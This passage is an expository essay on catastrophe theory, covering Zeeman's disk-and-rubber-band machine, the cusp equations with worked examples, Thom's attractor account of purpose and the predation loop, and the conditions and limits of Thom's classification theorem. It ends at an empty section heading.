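# Catastrophe theory's rise and backlash as a precedent for formalizing purposive behavior

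## Attractors, the cusp catastrophe and how the theory became popular

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that deals with sudden changes in systems whose conditions change gradually. For example, a beam buckles under a slowly increasing load, or a stock market climbs for months and then crashes. The French mathematician René Thom developed the theory in the 1960s and set it out in a book in 1972, and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman made it famous. During the 1970s Thom, Zeeman and others applied it to embryos, heartbeats and light, and also to dogs, prison disturbances, wars and markets. From 1976 a number of mathematicians, above all Héctor Sussmann and Raphael Zahler, objected that many of these models restated what people already knew, and that the theorem used to justify them did not support them.

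The dispute bears on whether anyone can define a purpose in exact terms, a question much older than catastrophe theory. Thom and Zeeman described a mood, a policy or the form of an embryo as a state towards which a system moves and to which it returns after a disturbance. Later writers have used the same idea to define a goal. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built his free energy principle around it, and Alex Flint's definition of an "optimizing system" relies on it. To judge any of these accounts, one has to separate the mathematics, most of which a cardboard toy can demonstrate, from what the modeller has added.

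### The disk and the rubber bands

*Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman's article in the April 1976 issue of *Scientific American*, describes a device made from a stiff cardboard disk and two rubber bands. A pin through the disk's centre holds it to a board and lets it turn. Both bands are attached to one point near the rim. The other end of one band is pinned to the board, well clear of the disk, and the experimenter holds the free end of the other. Zeeman recommended bands whose unstretched length is about the diameter of the disk. When the experimenter's hand moves slowly around on the side of the disk opposite the fixed pin, the disk turns slightly and smoothly most of the time, but at certain positions of the hand it swings right over to the other side.

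The angle of the disk is the machine's state, or behaviour variable. The two coordinates of the hand's position are the control factors. For any fixed position of the hand, the energy in the stretched bands, called the potential, depends on the disk's angle, and a graph of energy against angle has valleys and peaks. Friction drains energy from the moving disk, so it comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. That resting angle is an attractor, because the disk returns to it after a small push. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of angles from which the disk would end up there. When there are two valleys, the peaks between them separate the two basins.

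Zeeman called the process that carries the disk downhill "the dynamic". It keeps the disk at the bottom of its valley while the hand moves, and when that valley disappears, it quickly carries the disk to another. A disk with some weight overshoots and wobbles before it settles, instead of sliding straight down the slope as a gradient system would, but the resting places are the same. An attractor can also be a cycle rather than a single resting state. A bowed violin string repeats the same cycle of positions, and Zeeman counted the whole cycle as one attractor.

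If one marks the position of the hand each time the disk snaps to a new angle, the marks trace a diamond with inward-curving sides and four sharp corners, called the machine's bifurcation set. *Elastica catastrophe machine* (Cazzolli, Misseroni and Dal Corso, 2020), a modern engineering treatment, explains that the disk has one stable angle when the hand is outside the diamond and two when it is inside. The disk snaps only when the hand crosses the curve from inside to outside.

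The disk's energy can be pictured as a landscape, with the disk resting in a valley. As the hand enters the diamond, a second valley opens beside the first. The second becomes the deeper of the two as the hand moves on, but the disk stays in the first because a peak separates them. The disk swings across only when the hand leaves by the far side and the first valley flattens out and merges with the peak. If the hand instead backs out the way it came in, the second valley closes up and the disk never moves much. The disk therefore stays in its valley for as long as that valley exists, even when the other has lower energy.

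Each corner of the diamond is a cusp. At the corners nearest to and farthest from the disk, two valleys and a peak come together. At the two side corners, two peaks come together with a valley between them, a form Zeeman called a dual cusp.

The exact shape of the diamond is complicated for such a simple toy. *Catastrophe in Elastic Tensegrity Frameworks* (2020) shows that it lies on a curve whose polynomial equation has degree 72. Near the tip of a single cusp, though, a smooth change of coordinates makes the energy simple enough to work out by hand.

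### The cusp in numbers

Zeeman's article lists a standard potential for the cusp:

V = x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2

Here x is the behaviour variable, and a and b are the control factors. In a gradient system, x moves at a speed equal to the slope of V, in the downhill direction:

dx/dt = −dV/dx = a + bx − x³

The system is at rest where the right-hand side is zero, so the equilibria are the solutions of

x³ − bx = a

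When b is zero or negative, the left side of that equation always increases with x, so there is exactly one solution for every a, and the single attractor moves continuously as a changes. When b is positive, the left side rises, falls and rises again, and there are three solutions for a middle range of a. The outer two are stable because they are minima of V, while the middle one is a maximum and therefore unstable.

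A stable state disappears when it runs into the maximum. At that point V is flat to second order, which means that 3x² − b = 0, or x = ±√(b/3). Putting these values back into the equilibrium equation gives a = ∓(2b/3)√(b/3), and squaring both sides gives

27a² = 4b³

The bifurcation set, drawn on the plane of a and b, is a curve with a sharp point at the origin, opening towards positive b. There are two stable states inside the curve and one outside it.

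When b = 3, the formula becomes a² = 4, so the edges lie at a = −2 and a = 2. Suppose a starts at −3, where the only stable state is near x = −2.10, and rises slowly. Then x rises gradually, reaching −1 when a reaches 2. At that point the equilibrium equation factors as (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The double root at −1 is where the old minimum meets the maximum, and the only other equilibrium is 2, so x jumps from −1 to 2. If a then falls, x decreases gradually from 2 to 1 and jumps back only when a reaches −2, this time from 1 to −2.

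| a | x as a rises | x as a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2.00 | jumps from 1 to −2 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | jumps from −1 to 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

In the row for a = 1, the two minima lie at about −1.53 and 1.88, and the maximum at about −0.35 divides their basins. A system that starts below −0.35 ends at −1.53, and one that starts above it ends at 1.88. The potential is about −0.61 at the first minimum and −4.06 at the second. A system that arrived from negative a is therefore in the much shallower valley, and in the equation it stays there until a reaches 2.

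Real systems do not always stay in a minimum until it disappears. Zeeman pointed out that water normally boils and condenses at the same temperature and pressure, and that superheating it takes special care. For such cases he used a different rule, Maxwell's convention, under which the system moves to the deeper minimum as soon as there is one. In the example, both jumps would then come at a = 0, where the two minima are equally deep, so there would be no difference between going up and coming down. The potential is the same under both rules, so which rule a given system follows has to be found out separately.

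Zeeman called *a* the normal factor, because it pushes the behaviour one way or the other, and *b* the splitting factor, because increasing it drives the two stable states apart. Some models, including his well-known one of an angry and frightened dog, use the same surface but replace these factors with two opposing causes, whose axes lie on either side of the cusp.

### Five signs and seven forms

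Zeeman named five properties that occur together in a cusp: bimodality, sudden jumps, hysteresis, an inaccessible middle and divergence. The example has all five. For a between −2 and 2, x has two stable values, which is bimodality. At the jumps, x changes by three units, however slowly a changes. The jumps occur at different values of a depending on whether a is rising or falling, which is hysteresis, so a and b alone do not determine x; one also needs to know the system's history. With b at 3, no value of x between −1 and 1 is stable for any a, so the middle is inaccessible.

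Seeing divergence requires varying b. If a stays at 0.1 while b rises from −1 to 3, x moves smoothly from about 0.1 to about 1.75. If a stays at −0.1 instead, x moves from about −0.1 to about −1.75. The two systems start about 0.2 apart and end about 3.5 apart without either one jumping.

Zeeman turned the list into a working rule. A researcher who notices one of the five signs should look for the other four, and if more than one turns up, the process becomes a candidate for a cusp model. The rule is a reasonable way to get ideas, but it provides weak evidence, because although a cusp produces all five signs, other mechanisms can produce several of them. A thermostat programmed to switch the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 shows four. The heating is either on or off, has no state in between, changes suddenly, and switches at different temperatures when the room is warming and when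 it is cooling. This behavior comes from two numbers in a program, without a smooth potential.

The cusp is one of seven elementary catastrophes. Four have one behaviour variable: the fold, the cusp, the swallowtail and the butterfly, with one, two, three and four control factors respectively. The other three have two behaviour variables: the hyperbolic umbilic and the elliptic umbilic, with three control factors each, and the parabolic umbilic, with four. Bernard Morin, a blind French mathematician, named the swallowtail after the shape of its bifurcation set. After the cusp, Zeeman used the butterfly most. It allows a third stable state between the other two, and he used it to model a compromise opinion between "hawks" and "doves" and the recovery of patients with anorexia.

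Thom's classification theorem is the reason the list has seven entries. Zeeman summarized it by saying that with two causes the cusp "is the most complicated thing that can happen to the graph". The theorem supports something like this, but only near a point, for typical families of potentials, and for systems that minimize or maximize a function. The list stops at four control factors partly for convenience; the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold had already carried the classification much further. Zeeman thought the first seven were the most important because processes governed by position and time need at most four controls, three for space and one for time. That is a good reason in optics or embryology, but a war or a stock market may have more than four causes.

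### From the topology of the brain to *Scientific American*

Thom came to these ideas through a crisis in his own work. He had already lost heart by the time he received the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1958. In an interview that Papadopoulos (2022) quotes in *René Thom*, he recalled that other people were making the progress, in theories too algebraic for him to follow, and that he looked for uses for the mathematics he knew. In Strasbourg in 1959–60 he borrowed a spherical mirror and a prism from a physicist and made caustics, the bright curves where reflected or refracted rays bunch together, like the one on the surface of a cup of coffee in sunlight. He moved the apparatus slightly and watched the curves change shape. Some had sharp points that he had not expected, and he needed two or three years to understand why. The explanation was that light obeys a variational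 principle, which means that the paths of the rays are stationary points of a function, the travel time.

In a museum in Bonn, Thom saw plaster models of a developing frog embryo and recognised in their folds singularities he knew from topology. He also read Zeeman's paper "Topology of the brain", which he later dated to 1961 and credited with showing him that mathematics could model the most complicated biological activity. (Zeeman's biographer Ian Stewart dates Zeeman's work on the brain to 1965–6, so Thom's date may be wrong.) In 1961 Thom met Solomon Lefschetz, who was promoting the idea of structural stability in the West. A structurally stable system keeps the same qualitative form when its equations change slightly. Papadopoulos reports that Thom came to think structurally stable forms were the only ones anybody could understand.

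This appealed to biologists because, as Stewart (2016) explains in *Sir Erik Christopher Zeeman FRS 1925–2016*, they did not know the exact equations, so conclusions from any particular choice were doubtful. Thom looked instead for features that many different equations share, and he called this a "theory of models". According to Zeeman, Thom's first paper on it appeared in 1968. His book, *Stabilité structurelle et morphogénèse*, followed in 1972. About half of the book concerns embryology, and Thom presented it as the first systematic attempt to treat biological regulation in geometrical terms.

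Zeeman was also a topologist by training, and from 1964 he had been building a new mathematics department at the University of Warwick. Stewart (2020), in *Zeeman, Sir (Erik) Christopher (1925–2016)*, suggests that his change of direction began in Berkeley in 1966–7, where Stephen Smale was creating the modern theory of dynamical systems. Warwick devoted its 1968–9 research year to dynamical systems, and both Smale and Thom came. Zeeman spent the next year with Thom at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris, where he "learnt all about catastrophe theory" (quoted in *Erik Christopher Zeeman*, a biography in MacTutor, an online history of mathematics). He then returned to Warwick, put his other research aside and gave the first lecture course anywhere on catastrophe theory.

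Warwick had students and a steady flow of visitors, and its head of department, Zeeman, liked talking to people outside mathematics. He worked with biologists, economists and sociologists, among others. Thousands of copies of the notes from his 1973 course, which included a full proof of the classification theorem, circulated around the world, and in 1974 he spoke on applications at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Vancouver. He took the machine with him on his travels. Stewart repeats, without vouching for it, a story that when Zeeman told American immigration officials what the device was called, they cleared the room and had him arrested. The name may also have helped attract journalists. Thom had used "catastrophe" as a technical word for an abrupt change, and according to Stewart, the press spread "catastrophe theory" as the name of the whole enterprise.

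The *Scientific American* article of April 1976 brought the theory to its widest audience. Zeeman began with Newton, writing that for three hundred years scientists had built their models from differential equations, which can describe only smooth change, whereas the world is full of sudden transformations. This contrast is overdrawn. The equation for the cusp given above, dx/dt = a + bx − x³, is an ordinary differential equation, and the jump at a = 2 is a smooth solution that looks abrupt only because a changes much more slowly than x. Zeeman expected the most important uses of the new method to be in biology and the social sciences, and he hoped that it would provide "a mathematical language for the hitherto 'inexact' sciences".

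Readers probably remembered the range of examples. In a few pages Zeeman covered dogs, territorial fish, quarrels, self-pity, war, stock markets, boiling water, buckling beams and the light at the bottom of a swimming pool, and later anorexia. For a beam, one can write down the energy and derive the cusp from it. For a quarrel, Zeeman started from the observation that people under strong emotion either rage or give in, and drew a surface to fit it. He acknowledged this difference, saying that the animal and human models were only phenomenological and did not yet explain the behaviour. He looked forward to seeing such models tested by experiment in the coming decade, and wrote that only then could anyone judge the method's worth. Much later, in a remark quoted by MacTutor, he said that several of his predictions had been confirmed, some had been refuted and others had yet to be tested.

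### Why attractors looked like purposes

People explain purposive behaviour by the outcome it tends to bring about, as when they say that a fish turns on an intruder in order to protect its nest. Such explanations had long troubled scientists, since the outcome lies in the future and cannot act on the present. Attractors seemed to remove the difficulty. A system with an attractor reaches the same end from many starting points and comes back if something disturbs it, so anyone who knows the end state can predict a great deal without knowing the route. Yet at each moment the system only follows the local slope. Zeeman compared an attractor to a magnet that draws in everything within its range. He looked for attractors in the brain, which he thought were probably in the limbic system, and treated a mood as an attractor and a change of mood as the loss of one. In his model of war, a government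 keeps adjusting its policy to gain support, and this adjustment plays the role that friction plays for the disk. The model thus describes striving, in the ordinary sense of the word, with the same equation as the stretching of a rubber band. But the cardboard disk also reaches one end from many starting points and returns when pushed, and nobody thinks it is trying to do anything. Anyone can work out the disk's energy from the rubber bands before watching it move, but Zeeman had no such function for self-pity. He granted that the neural mechanism was unknown, and inferred from the mood's stability that it must be an attractor.

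## René Thom's account of purpose in living things

Zeeman used attractors to model particular kinds of behaviour, but Thom wanted a general account of how living things get their forms and come to act towards ends. He expected to find both in the same geometry. In a 1980 letter, quoted at the head of Papadopoulos's essay, Thom summed up his metaphysics as an attempt to turn the conceptual into the geometric and the logical into the dynamic. He tried to do this for purpose in his 1972 book, translated into English as *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis*, and again in *Semiophysics*, published in French in 1988.

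### From the chreod to the attractor

Embryos were a natural place to start because they seem to develop toward a goal without a mind to guide them. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, smaller larva. Driesch eventually concluded that some non-material agent must steer development. C. H. Waddington, the British embryologist who wrote the foreword to Thom's book, offered a more sober picture, comparing a developing tissue to a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. If something nudges the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back and continues down. Waddington called such a path a chreod, from the Greek words for "necessary" and "path". After a disturbance, the tissue catches up with the stage it would have reached anyway, rather than returning to the stage it was at.

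An attractor, as defined so far, is a state or a repeating cycle, whereas a tissue on a chreod keeps changing. Thom reconciled the two by separating fast changes from slow ones. The chemistry inside a cell settles quickly. The cell's position in the embryo and the embryo's age change more slowly, so he treated them as the control factors. At any place and moment, the chemistry rests at an attractor, which determines the cell's tissue type. The attractor drifts as the embryo ages, and a disturbed cell returns to the attractor's new position. This moving attractor is the floor of Waddington's valley. Where an attractor disappears, the chemistry moves to a different one, and a boundary forms between two tissues.

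The simplest example is the divergence of the cusp in a row of cells, where *a* is position along the row and *b* rises with time. Nearby cells on either side of *a* = 0 start with almost the same chemistry but become chemically very different, so a nearly uniform row turns into two tissues with a border between them.

Thom generalized this into a set of numbered theses, some of which Laetus in Praesens' *Challenges to Comprehension Implied by the Logo* reproduces. On this view, forms come into being and perish when attractors disappear and others capture the system. Every natural process breaks up into "structurally stable islands", which are the chreods. S. Peter Tsatsanis, who edited the interviews in Thom's *To Predict is not to Explain* (2010), quotes the usual reason for insisting on structural stability, which is that nobody can repeat a natural process under exactly the same conditions,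 so anything observers see repeatedly must survive small changes.

This definition changes the meaning of Waddington's word in a way that matters for purpose, because returning after a disturbance and being structurally stable are separate properties. A system governed by dx/dt = x moves away from zero, and it still moves away from a point near zero if the equation changes slightly, so it is structurally stable even though it never returns after a disturbance. A system governed by dx/dt = −x³ returns to zero after every push, but it is not structurally stable. Its equation is the cusp equation with a and b both at zero, and the smallest positive b gives it two stable states instead of one. Driesch's larvae looked purposive because they recovered from disturbances, whereas structural stability explains why embryos with slightly different genes, at slightly different temperatures, turn out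 alike. Thom wanted attractors that were also structurally stable, but evidence for either property is not evidence for the other.

Thom had no equations for the chemistry of any embryo and thought he could do without them. (Biologists today do fit landscapes of this kind to data from real cells.) In a passage reproduced on the University of Hong Kong's page *the independence of the substrate*, he proposed a purely geometrical theory of form that would not depend on the material of the forms or the forces that make them. He acknowledged that experimenters used to living matter would find this hard to believe, and he named the Scottish biologist D'Arcy Thompson as a forerunner. If the material makes no difference, the geometry that describes a tissue may also describe a nervous system, and Thom went on to apply it to animals that hunt.

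### The hungry predator

Predation is a good test for any theory of purpose. *For a Naturalist Approach to Anticipation*, a later paper that builds on Thom's model, treats predation as a prime example of an anticipating system because a hunting animal's behaviour makes sense only in light of a capture that has not happened yet. Thom drew predation as a closed path that goes once around the tip of a cusp in the plane of the two control factors.

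Thom's account starts with a predator resting after a meal. As it grows hungry, an image of the prey takes over its nervous system. Thom said that the hungry predator *is* its prey, meaning that for the time being it has no self apart from what it wants. When a real prey animal appears, the predator recognises it and, because the prey is now outside it, becomes itself again. Thom called this moment a catastrophe of perception. The predator then chases and captures the prey, after which only the predator is left. It eats and rests, and the cycle repeats.

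The standard cusp shows how the path produces this sequence. The numbers below are only illustrative and use the equation x³ − bx = a from the previous section.

| a | b | Stable values of x | Thom's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 0.82 | the fed predator rests |
| −3 | −3 | −0.82 | hunger grows |
| −3 | 3 | −2.10 | the image of the prey has taken over |
| −2 | 3 | −2.00, and a new one appears at 1.00 | the prey comes into view |
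| 0 | 3 | −1.73 and 1.73 | the chase |
| 2 | 3 | the old one vanishes at −1.00, leaving 2.00 | the capture |
| 3 | 3 | 2.10 | the predator alone |

The path returns from the last row to the first as b falls from 3 to −3, and x decreases smoothly from 2.10 to 0.82. When b is negative there is only one stable state, so the fed predator can turn into the hungry one without a jump.

In this account, the image of the prey serves as the goal. This avoids the old problem of causes that lie in the future, because the image is in the animal now, whether or not a capture follows. It also fits a remark of Thom's that Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014) quotes from the interviews: "If one doesn't have a concept of an object, one can't recognize it." A predator that already carries the form of its prey is ready to notice it. But nothing in the cusp makes the image an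 image of prey, because the cusp has only two minima, which Thom named "predator" and "prey".

Thom offered evidence that predators really take on the form of their prey. He pointed out that in many societies a hunt begins with a dance in which a hunter wears the prey's skin and imitates its movements. He also mentioned animals with bait organs, such as the wormlike tip he described on a lamprey's tongue, and thought one could hardly explain them unless the predator's genes contained some simulation of the prey's mind. Natural selection explains these organs more simply, since predators whose bait organs happened to attract more prey left more offspring. The dance shows what people think about hunting, and people can think about prey without being governed by a minimum of a potential.

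In *Semiophysics* Thom tried to explain how such images come to influence an animal. He called a form salient if it stands out from its background, as a flash or a sudden noise does, and pregnant if it matters to the animal's survival, as food, mates and enemies do. In his account, pregnance spreads from one form to another almost as a fluid would. When Pavlov rang a bell before feeding his dogs, the pregnance of the meat flowed into the bell, and the dogs came to salivate at the sound. Thom could thus describe how an animal comes to pursue signs of its goal as well as the goal itself. But psychologists already knew that the dogs salivated at the bell, and "pregnance" adds a name and a metaphor to that finding.

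### What the geometry adds

Thom's strange claim that a hungry predator is its prey came from the geometry of the cusp, not from watching animals. Any path that goes once around the tip enters the two-state region by one edge and leaves by the other. A new minimum appears on the way in, and the older one disappears on the way out. If the older minimum were the predator and the new one the prey, the prey would end up swallowing the predator. Thom avoided this by assigning the older minimum to the image of the prey. The mathematics thus led him to a claim that nobody would have made otherwise.

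Thom could have chosen a different path. If the controls enter by the edge at a = −2, turn around, and leave by the same edge, the new minimum appears and then disappears, while the old one survives throughout. This path can represent a kill or an escape, depending on how one labels the minima. If the old minimum is the predator and the new one the prey, the path describes an ordinary capture, and the predator can remain itself throughout. Under Thom's labels, it describes a failed hunt, because the animal ends where it began, hungry and possessed by the image of its prey.

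The equation leaves out two more parts of the story. First, under the rule that a system stays in its valley until the valley disappears, x jumps only at the capture. A second valley opens when the prey comes into view, but the system remains in the first, so the equation has no counterpart to the predator's sudden return to itself at that moment. Second, the cusp equation determines x for given values of a and b but not how a and b change. Thom drew their path himself, much as the experimenter moved the controls of Zeeman's machine by hand. The most purposive thing about a predator, that it gets hungry again and goes back to hunting, is in the model only because Thom drew it as part of that path.

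*Predation and generation processes through a new representation of the cusp catastrophe* (1997) tries to repair the model by splitting the potential into two, one for each of the conflicting pregnances. It presents the result as more accurate and less problematic than Thom's original, and also covers digestion, pregnancy and childbirth. Thom had already used the idea of capture to explain why languages prefer some word orders to others. He thought that a sentence such as "The cat eats the mouse" has the shape of a capture, because the subject survives the event and the object may not.

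### Final causes and Aristotle

Aristotle taught that a full explanation of a thing may include what it is made of, what form it has, what set it going, and what it is for, known as its final cause. Modern science had largely abandoned final causes, and biologists who slipped into saying that the heart exists to pump blood often felt they should apologise. Thom thought these biologists were describing something real but lacked the mathematics for it.

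He already knew from optics that one process can have two correct descriptions, only one of which mentions an end. One can say that light travels from a lamp to a point under water by a path of stationary travel time, as if it knew in advance where it was going. One can also say that it goes straight and bends at the surface by a fixed rule. Both give the same path, and a physicist may use whichever is more convenient. In an attractor Thom saw the same possibility for living things. An embryologist can describe development by the form in which it ends, while at each moment the cells respond only to local conditions. The final cause becomes a way of describing the whole process, and it no longer competes with the chemistry. (Engineers had made a similar move in the 1940s when they defined purpose by feedback.)

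Thom reached this position before he had studied Aristotle. The 1972 book has epigraphs from Heraclitus, whom Thom credited with all the basic intuitions about how forms arise. *Topology and Biology* (Papadopoulos, 2018) quotes the foreword to *Semiophysics*, where Thom wrote that he had discovered Aristotle only recently and almost by chance: "It was fascinating reading, almost from the start." Reading Aristotle also returned him to an early interest. He had wanted to study the philosophy of science when he entered the École Normale Supérieure, but the director talked him into mathematics.

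Thom read Aristotle in Greek and found largely his own ideas there. Aristotle distinguished what happens by nature, always or for the most part, from what happens by accident. Thom recognised in this the mathematician's distinction between generic cases, which survive small changes, and exceptional ones. He also saw a bifurcation in Aristotle's division of a genus into species. Aristotle knew that some animals regrow lost parts and that certain eggs produce several individuals when divided, which is close to what Driesch found. In the *Physics*, Aristotle also gave what amounts to an excellent verbal definition of an attractor when he wrote that natural things move continuously from a principle within them towards some completion, and tend to the same end unless something prevents them.

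The agreement is real, but it shows only that the idea is old. Aristotle also saw a difficulty that Thom's geometry does not address. In the same book of the *Physics*, he mocked a poet for calling death the end for which a man was born, because an end has to be what is best, not merely what comes last. A corpse is a very stable state, and every animal reaches it from any starting point and despite any disturbance, so death has a larger basin of attraction than any healthy adult form. Anyone who defines an organism's purpose as the state it settles into therefore needs some further reason to prefer the adult to the corpse. Thom could correctly say that the adult is an attractor for the fast chemistry during life, but then the person building the model singles out the right attractor by choosing the timescale.

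### Prediction and the exchange with Zeeman

Thom thought his models could be worth having even if they predicted nothing. In the 1972 book he asked readers to imagine an experimental curve and two theories that each fit it imperfectly. The first theory gives a curve that is closer to the data but has the wrong shape. The second gives one that is further off on average but rises and falls in the right places. Thom expected most scientists to keep the second theory, because a curve of the right shape is a better clue to the mechanism. The University of Hong Kong's outline of that chapter also includes his contrast between Descartes, who explained everything and calculated nothing, and Newton, who did the reverse.

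Thom was right that people can predict something without explaining it. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from arithmetical patterns without any idea of what the moon was. But the example of the two curves starts from a measured curve, so anyone can reject the theory with the wrong shape by comparing it with the data. There is no such curve for the predation loop. In 1972 Thom still hoped that there might be one someday. In a passage that Papadopoulos quotes, he wrote that he had put Heraclitus's intuitions into a framework that would make them "some day accessible to quantitative analysis".

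Thom and Zeeman argued about this in the proceedings of a 1974 symposium at Warwick, published in 1975. Thom surveyed the theory's present state and prospects, Zeeman replied, and Thom answered him, but they did not reach agreement. Thom was modest about what the theory could do in practice. He suggested that it might share the fate of psychoanalysis, whose main discoveries he thought were true but had done little to cure patients. Zeeman wanted models that experimenters could test, and thought the theory would have to win scientists' acceptance that way.

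The mathematics partly supports both Thom and Zeeman. The theory treats two potentials as the same if a smooth change of coordinates turns one into the other, so it ignores stretching and bending of the axes and does not preserve numerical values. Knowing only that a system has a cusp somewhere, one cannot calculate the level of hunger at which a predator will attack, and Thom had good reason to warn against expecting that. But these coordinate changes do preserve the number of stable states and the presence of hysteresis, which an experimenter can look for. Zeeman's demand was therefore reasonable even for a purely qualitative theory, provided that the modeller says beforehand what the axes stand for.

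### Can such an account be wrong?

Two years after the exchange appeared, Thom (1977) conceded more than Zeeman had asked for. In *What is Catastrophe Theory about?*, he wrote that readers should not compare catastrophe theory with Newton's theory of gravitation or Darwin's theory of evolution, because experiments can neither prove nor falsify it. He credited the point to the British biologist Lewis Wolpert, who had told him at a meeting that "a theory which explains everything explains nothing". After some thought, Thom accepted the objection as "perfectly valid". He also declined to exempt catastrophe theory from experiment by calling it mathematics.

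Later uses of the predation loop support Wolpert's point. The repaired model of 1997 fits pregnancy as readily as hunting, and Carney's *Advertising and the Predation Loop* applies the loop to advertisements. A scheme that fits such different cases may capture something they share. It may also be so loose that it fits any episode with a before, a crisis and an after, and the ease of relabeling the two minima suggests that it is. Thom acknowledged this danger in a note to the 1972 book, where he observed that fortune-tellers study the shapes of tea leaves and match them to a client's troubles. He did not think the method absurd, since the leaves and the troubles might happen to share a form, but he added that anyone who tried to classify all such resemblances once and for all would be on the way to delirium.

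Boutot (1993) gives the fullest philosophical defence of the theory in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*. He granted that its practical results were limited, but argued that critics who faulted it for giving people no new power over nature should also judge it by its implications for philosophy and the theory of knowledge, which he considered revolutionary. He saw the theory as the start of a science that aims more to understand reality than to act on it, and that can serve as a modern philosophy of nature.

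This is a good answer to anyone who complains that the theory is useless. Cosmology is no worse because nobody can do anything to a distant galaxy. But new observations regularly show that some cosmologists are wrong. Wolpert was asking what the theory rules out, not what it is useful for, and nothing Boutot wrote about understanding and action answers that question. If every possible hunt fits the loop, people learn nothing new about hunting from it.

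A better defence would treat catastrophe theory as a language. Nobody tries to falsify French or the calculus, although people can state false things in both. Thom sometimes came close to this view, as when he described the theory's wider ambitions as a "dubious methodology" in a foreword that Tsatsanis quotes. This defence would answer Wolpert's objection to the theory as a whole, but each model would still need its own evidence. The claim that "the hungry predator is its prey", for example, would need evidence about animals.

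Thom's career may have made him less worried about this than he should have been. Papadopoulos relates that Thom's supervisor, Henri Cartan, had him cut a chapter from his doctoral thesis in 1951 because it was too unclear to fix in time. The chapter was about cobordism, a way of classifying shapes by what they can jointly bound, and it grew into the work that won Thom the Fields Medal. So he had once been right about something the experts around him could not follow. But other mathematicians could eventually check his proofs and confirm those theorems, whereas Thom admitted in 1977 that no experiment could confirm catastrophe theory.

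## What Thom's classification theorem proves about a model

Catastrophe theory is built around a proved result, Thom's classification theorem. Its critics in the 1970s disputed what the theorem implies about a particular animal, crowd or market, not the theorem itself. The theorem has several conditions, and a model must meet all of them for the conclusion to apply.

The theorem concerns a potential V that depends smoothly on any number of behaviour variables and on at most four control factors. For each setting of the controls, V has equilibria, the points where its slope is zero in every direction. The equilibria for all settings together make up the behaviour surface, which for the standard cusp is the surface x³ − bx = a. Thom, with essential help from the mathematicians Bernard Malgrange and John Mather, established three things about typical families of potentials:

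1. The behaviour surface is smooth and has as many dimensions as there are controls.
2. Near any point where equilibria merge, a smooth change of coordinates turns V into one of the seven standard forms, possibly upside down and with the squares of some further variables added.
3. A small enough change to the whole family leaves those forms as they are.

With one control, the only form is the fold. With two, the only forms are the fold and the cusp.

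### What a modeller has to supply

The first condition is that a smooth potential exists. Thom usually had no specific potential to offer, and he acknowledged this. In a passage from *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* reproduced in *Continuous models*, he described the essence of his method as "supposing a priori the existence of a differential model" and drawing conclusions from that assumption alone, without knowing what the model is.

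The assumption can fail even in physics. Zeeman placed the critical point of a fluid, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, at the tip of a cusp he derived from van der Waals' equation, a nineteenth-century approximation. In the standard cusp with a = 0, the two stable states lie 2√b apart, so the gap grows as the square root of the distance from the tip. No smooth change of coordinates alters that exponent. In real fluids, the difference in density between liquid and vapour grows more nearly as the cube root of the distance below the critical temperature. A real fluid therefore has no smooth potential of the kind the theorem requires at its critical point, even though van der Waals' equation has a cusp there.

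Many systems have no potential. A gradient system lowers V along its whole path, so it can never return to a state it has left, and therefore it cannot oscillate. *Cusp bifurcation*, a reference article, explains that even in a system with many variables and no potential, the equilibria that merge at a cusp do so along a single curve, called a centre manifold. Motion along a curve always has a potential, because one can integrate the speed. The cusp therefore appears in many systems that the theorem does not cover, provided that they have equilibria and only one direction is losing its stability.

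In the theorem's exact sense of "typical", any family close enough to a typical one is also typical, and an arbitrarily small change can make any other family typical. The family V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2, with b as the only control, is not typical. Its one minimum splits into two equally deep ones as b rises through zero, but Thom's list allows only folds when there is one control. Adding the term −ax, with a fixed at a tiny nonzero value, turns the split into one smooth branch and a separate fold. But if left and right are interchangeable in the system, a must be exactly zero, and the theorem does not apply. A modeller therefore needs an argument that the system has no such symmetry. Measurements alone cannot show this, because every untypical family has typical ones within measurement error.

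The limit of four controls applies to everything that varies, whether or not the modeller plots it. With five controls, Thom's list has eleven forms, and with six it is infinite. Someone who models a riot with two factors has to hold all other factors constant or show that they make no difference.

The theorem is also local. It describes the surface in some neighbourhood of a singular point, without giving the neighbourhood's size. Take the equation

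x³ − (b − b²/5)x = a

Near b = 0 this is the standard cusp, apart from a slight bending of the b axis. A modeller who studied only small values of b would call b the splitting factor and expect the two stable states to keep moving apart as b increases. They are furthest apart at b = 2.5, where they lie at about ±1.12 when a is zero. Then they approach each other, and at b = 5 they merge in a second cusp. The modeller could not have predicted this from the theorem.

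The theorem holds only up to smooth changes of coordinates, so it cannot identify the control factors. Suppose a behaviour depends on two measured quantities, p and q, and has a cusp with its tip at p = q = 5. If a = p − 5 and b = q − 5, then p is the normal factor and q is the splitting factor. If a = p − q and b = p + q − 10, then p and q are opposing causes. If a = q − 5 and b = 5 − p, then q is the normal factor, and raising p brings the stable states together. A smooth change of coordinates turns any of these models into any other. To choose among them, a researcher has to vary p and q and observe how the behaviour changes.

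The theorem sets no scale either, since replacing a by 1,000a is also a smooth change. Its nearest thing to a numerical prediction is a few exponents that smooth changes leave unaltered. The two-state region is (4b/3)√(b/3) wide, so when b quadruples, the width increases eightfold. Close enough to the tip, the same relation holds after any smooth change of units. But to check this, a researcher would need accurate measurements near the tip, and would have to determine from the data how near they must be.

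The behaviour variable raises the same problem. Zeeman wrote that in a model of the brain it might represent the states of billions of neurons, and that one can always pick a single variable to plot the surface against. This is correct near the tip of a cusp, where almost any quantity that changes along the centre manifold will work. Further away, two very different brain states may have the same mood score. The plotted surface may then cross itself, and the score no longer identifies the state.

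### Two sentences from 1976

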